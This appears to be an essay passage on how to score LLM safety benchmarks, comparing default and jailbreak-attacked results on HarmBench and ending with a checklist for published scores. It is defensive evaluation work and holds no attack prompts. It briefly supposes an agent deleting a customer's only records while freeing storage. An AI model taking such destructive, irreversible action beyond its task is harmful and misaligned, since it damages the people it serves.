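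A system guarding dangerous knowledge, such as methods for making biological weapons, has to withstand its most capable attacker, because one complete answer can do lasting harm. Its operator should look at the most effective attack or the effort needed to break the system. Either should be measured on that subject, since a good average over eleven kinds of harm could hide a failure there, and on the whole system, including its filters. The system also needs a good default score, because nobody needs a jailbreak if the model answers the plain question. If the developer releases the weights, the score without filters matters instead.

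### The case for one number

Separate scores for every condition, attack and kind of harm would be hard to use. A single score lets someone comparing thirty models quickly drop the worst, and it gives every developer a clear target. Stewart and colleagues criticise aggregate scores but accept that one can still rank overall safety and that this is enough for some purposes. On HarmBench alone, closed models averaged 0.776 in their data and open ones 0.507, a difference large enough for a buyer to notice without a detailed profile.

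Models also often rank similarly in the two conditions. In a comparison outside the HELM mean, Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on HarmBench requests with and without an automated attack. The scores correlate at 0.86, with a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 0.97. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in both conditions, and the same three models scored lowest in both. When two scores are this closely correlated, averaging them loses little information about which models are generally weak.

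But that correlation depends on including models with a wide range of default scores, from 0.451 to 0.981. Claude 3 Haiku beat Llama 3 8B by almost 19 points by default (0.913 against 0.727), yet their scores under attack were nearly the same (0.625 and 0.630). GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o were two points apart by default and 14 under attack. A buyer who has already ruled out the weakest models is usually choosing between pairs like these, where the default score is a poor guide to safety under attack.

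A better formula can separate models that the plain average ties. Measured by straight-line distance from a perfect 100 in both conditions, model A is 40 points away and B is 29. But this formula favours B for every use, including the homework helper, where A would be safer. Any single number weights the two conditions the same way for all readers, even though the share of attacks they face may vary widely. Publishers can offer one for quick comparison as long as they print the default and under-attack scores beside it.

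### Why one trait would still need two scores

Reporting default safety and safety under attack separately would be worthwhile even if they were one trait, because plain and attacked requests distinguish models at different levels of that trait. In the earlier item response example, two fairly safe models scored so close to the maximum by default that only 0.6 points separated them, while under attack the gap was 46.2 points.

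The opposite happens with very weak models. Under the same equation, models at θ = −3 and θ = −4 would score 50% and 12% on plain requests, but both would score below 0.3% under attack. Almost all of the difference between them is in the default score, so a leaderboard that published only attack results would make them look equally bad.

Averaging can hide the useful score. Suppose a benchmark takes the mean of four plain tests and one test under attack, and the two safer models differ by 0.6 points on each plain test and by 46.2 on the one under attack. Their means will differ by less than 10 points, so someone who saw only the means could mistake a large difference in safety under attack for a modest one.

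Neither a default score nor an under-attack score covers harmful actions by agents that nobody attacked. An agent is a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a company's files. If asked to free up storage, an agent might delete the only copy of a customer's records, even though the request was harmless. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark evaluates only written answers to harmful requests and leaves out agents.

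### Checklist for a published score

- *Conditions.* Did the testers send plain requests, attacked requests or both, and how much does each count towards the total?
- *Summary.* Does an attack figure give the average over attacks, the most effective attack, or the share of requests that any attack broke?
- *Effort.* How many tries did each request get? Chouldechova and colleagues liken mismatched comparisons to setting one treatment's two-year survival rate against another's three-year rate.
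- *Definition of success.* Do the scores being compared use the same requests and the same standard for an unsafe answer?
- *Judge.* How often did the judge disagree with people, measured separately for plain and attacked requests and for different models?
- *Room to differ.* Are most models near the maximum? Even a perfect result on 264 requests is compatible with a true unsafe rate of about 1.1%.
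- *System.* Did the testers use the product's own system prompt and filters, and is the tested version still the one on offer?
- *Harmless requests.* How often did the model refuse these, both plainly worded and in the same disguises as the attacks?
- *Reference.* If the score is a relative grade, which system sets the standard, and has it changed since the last release?
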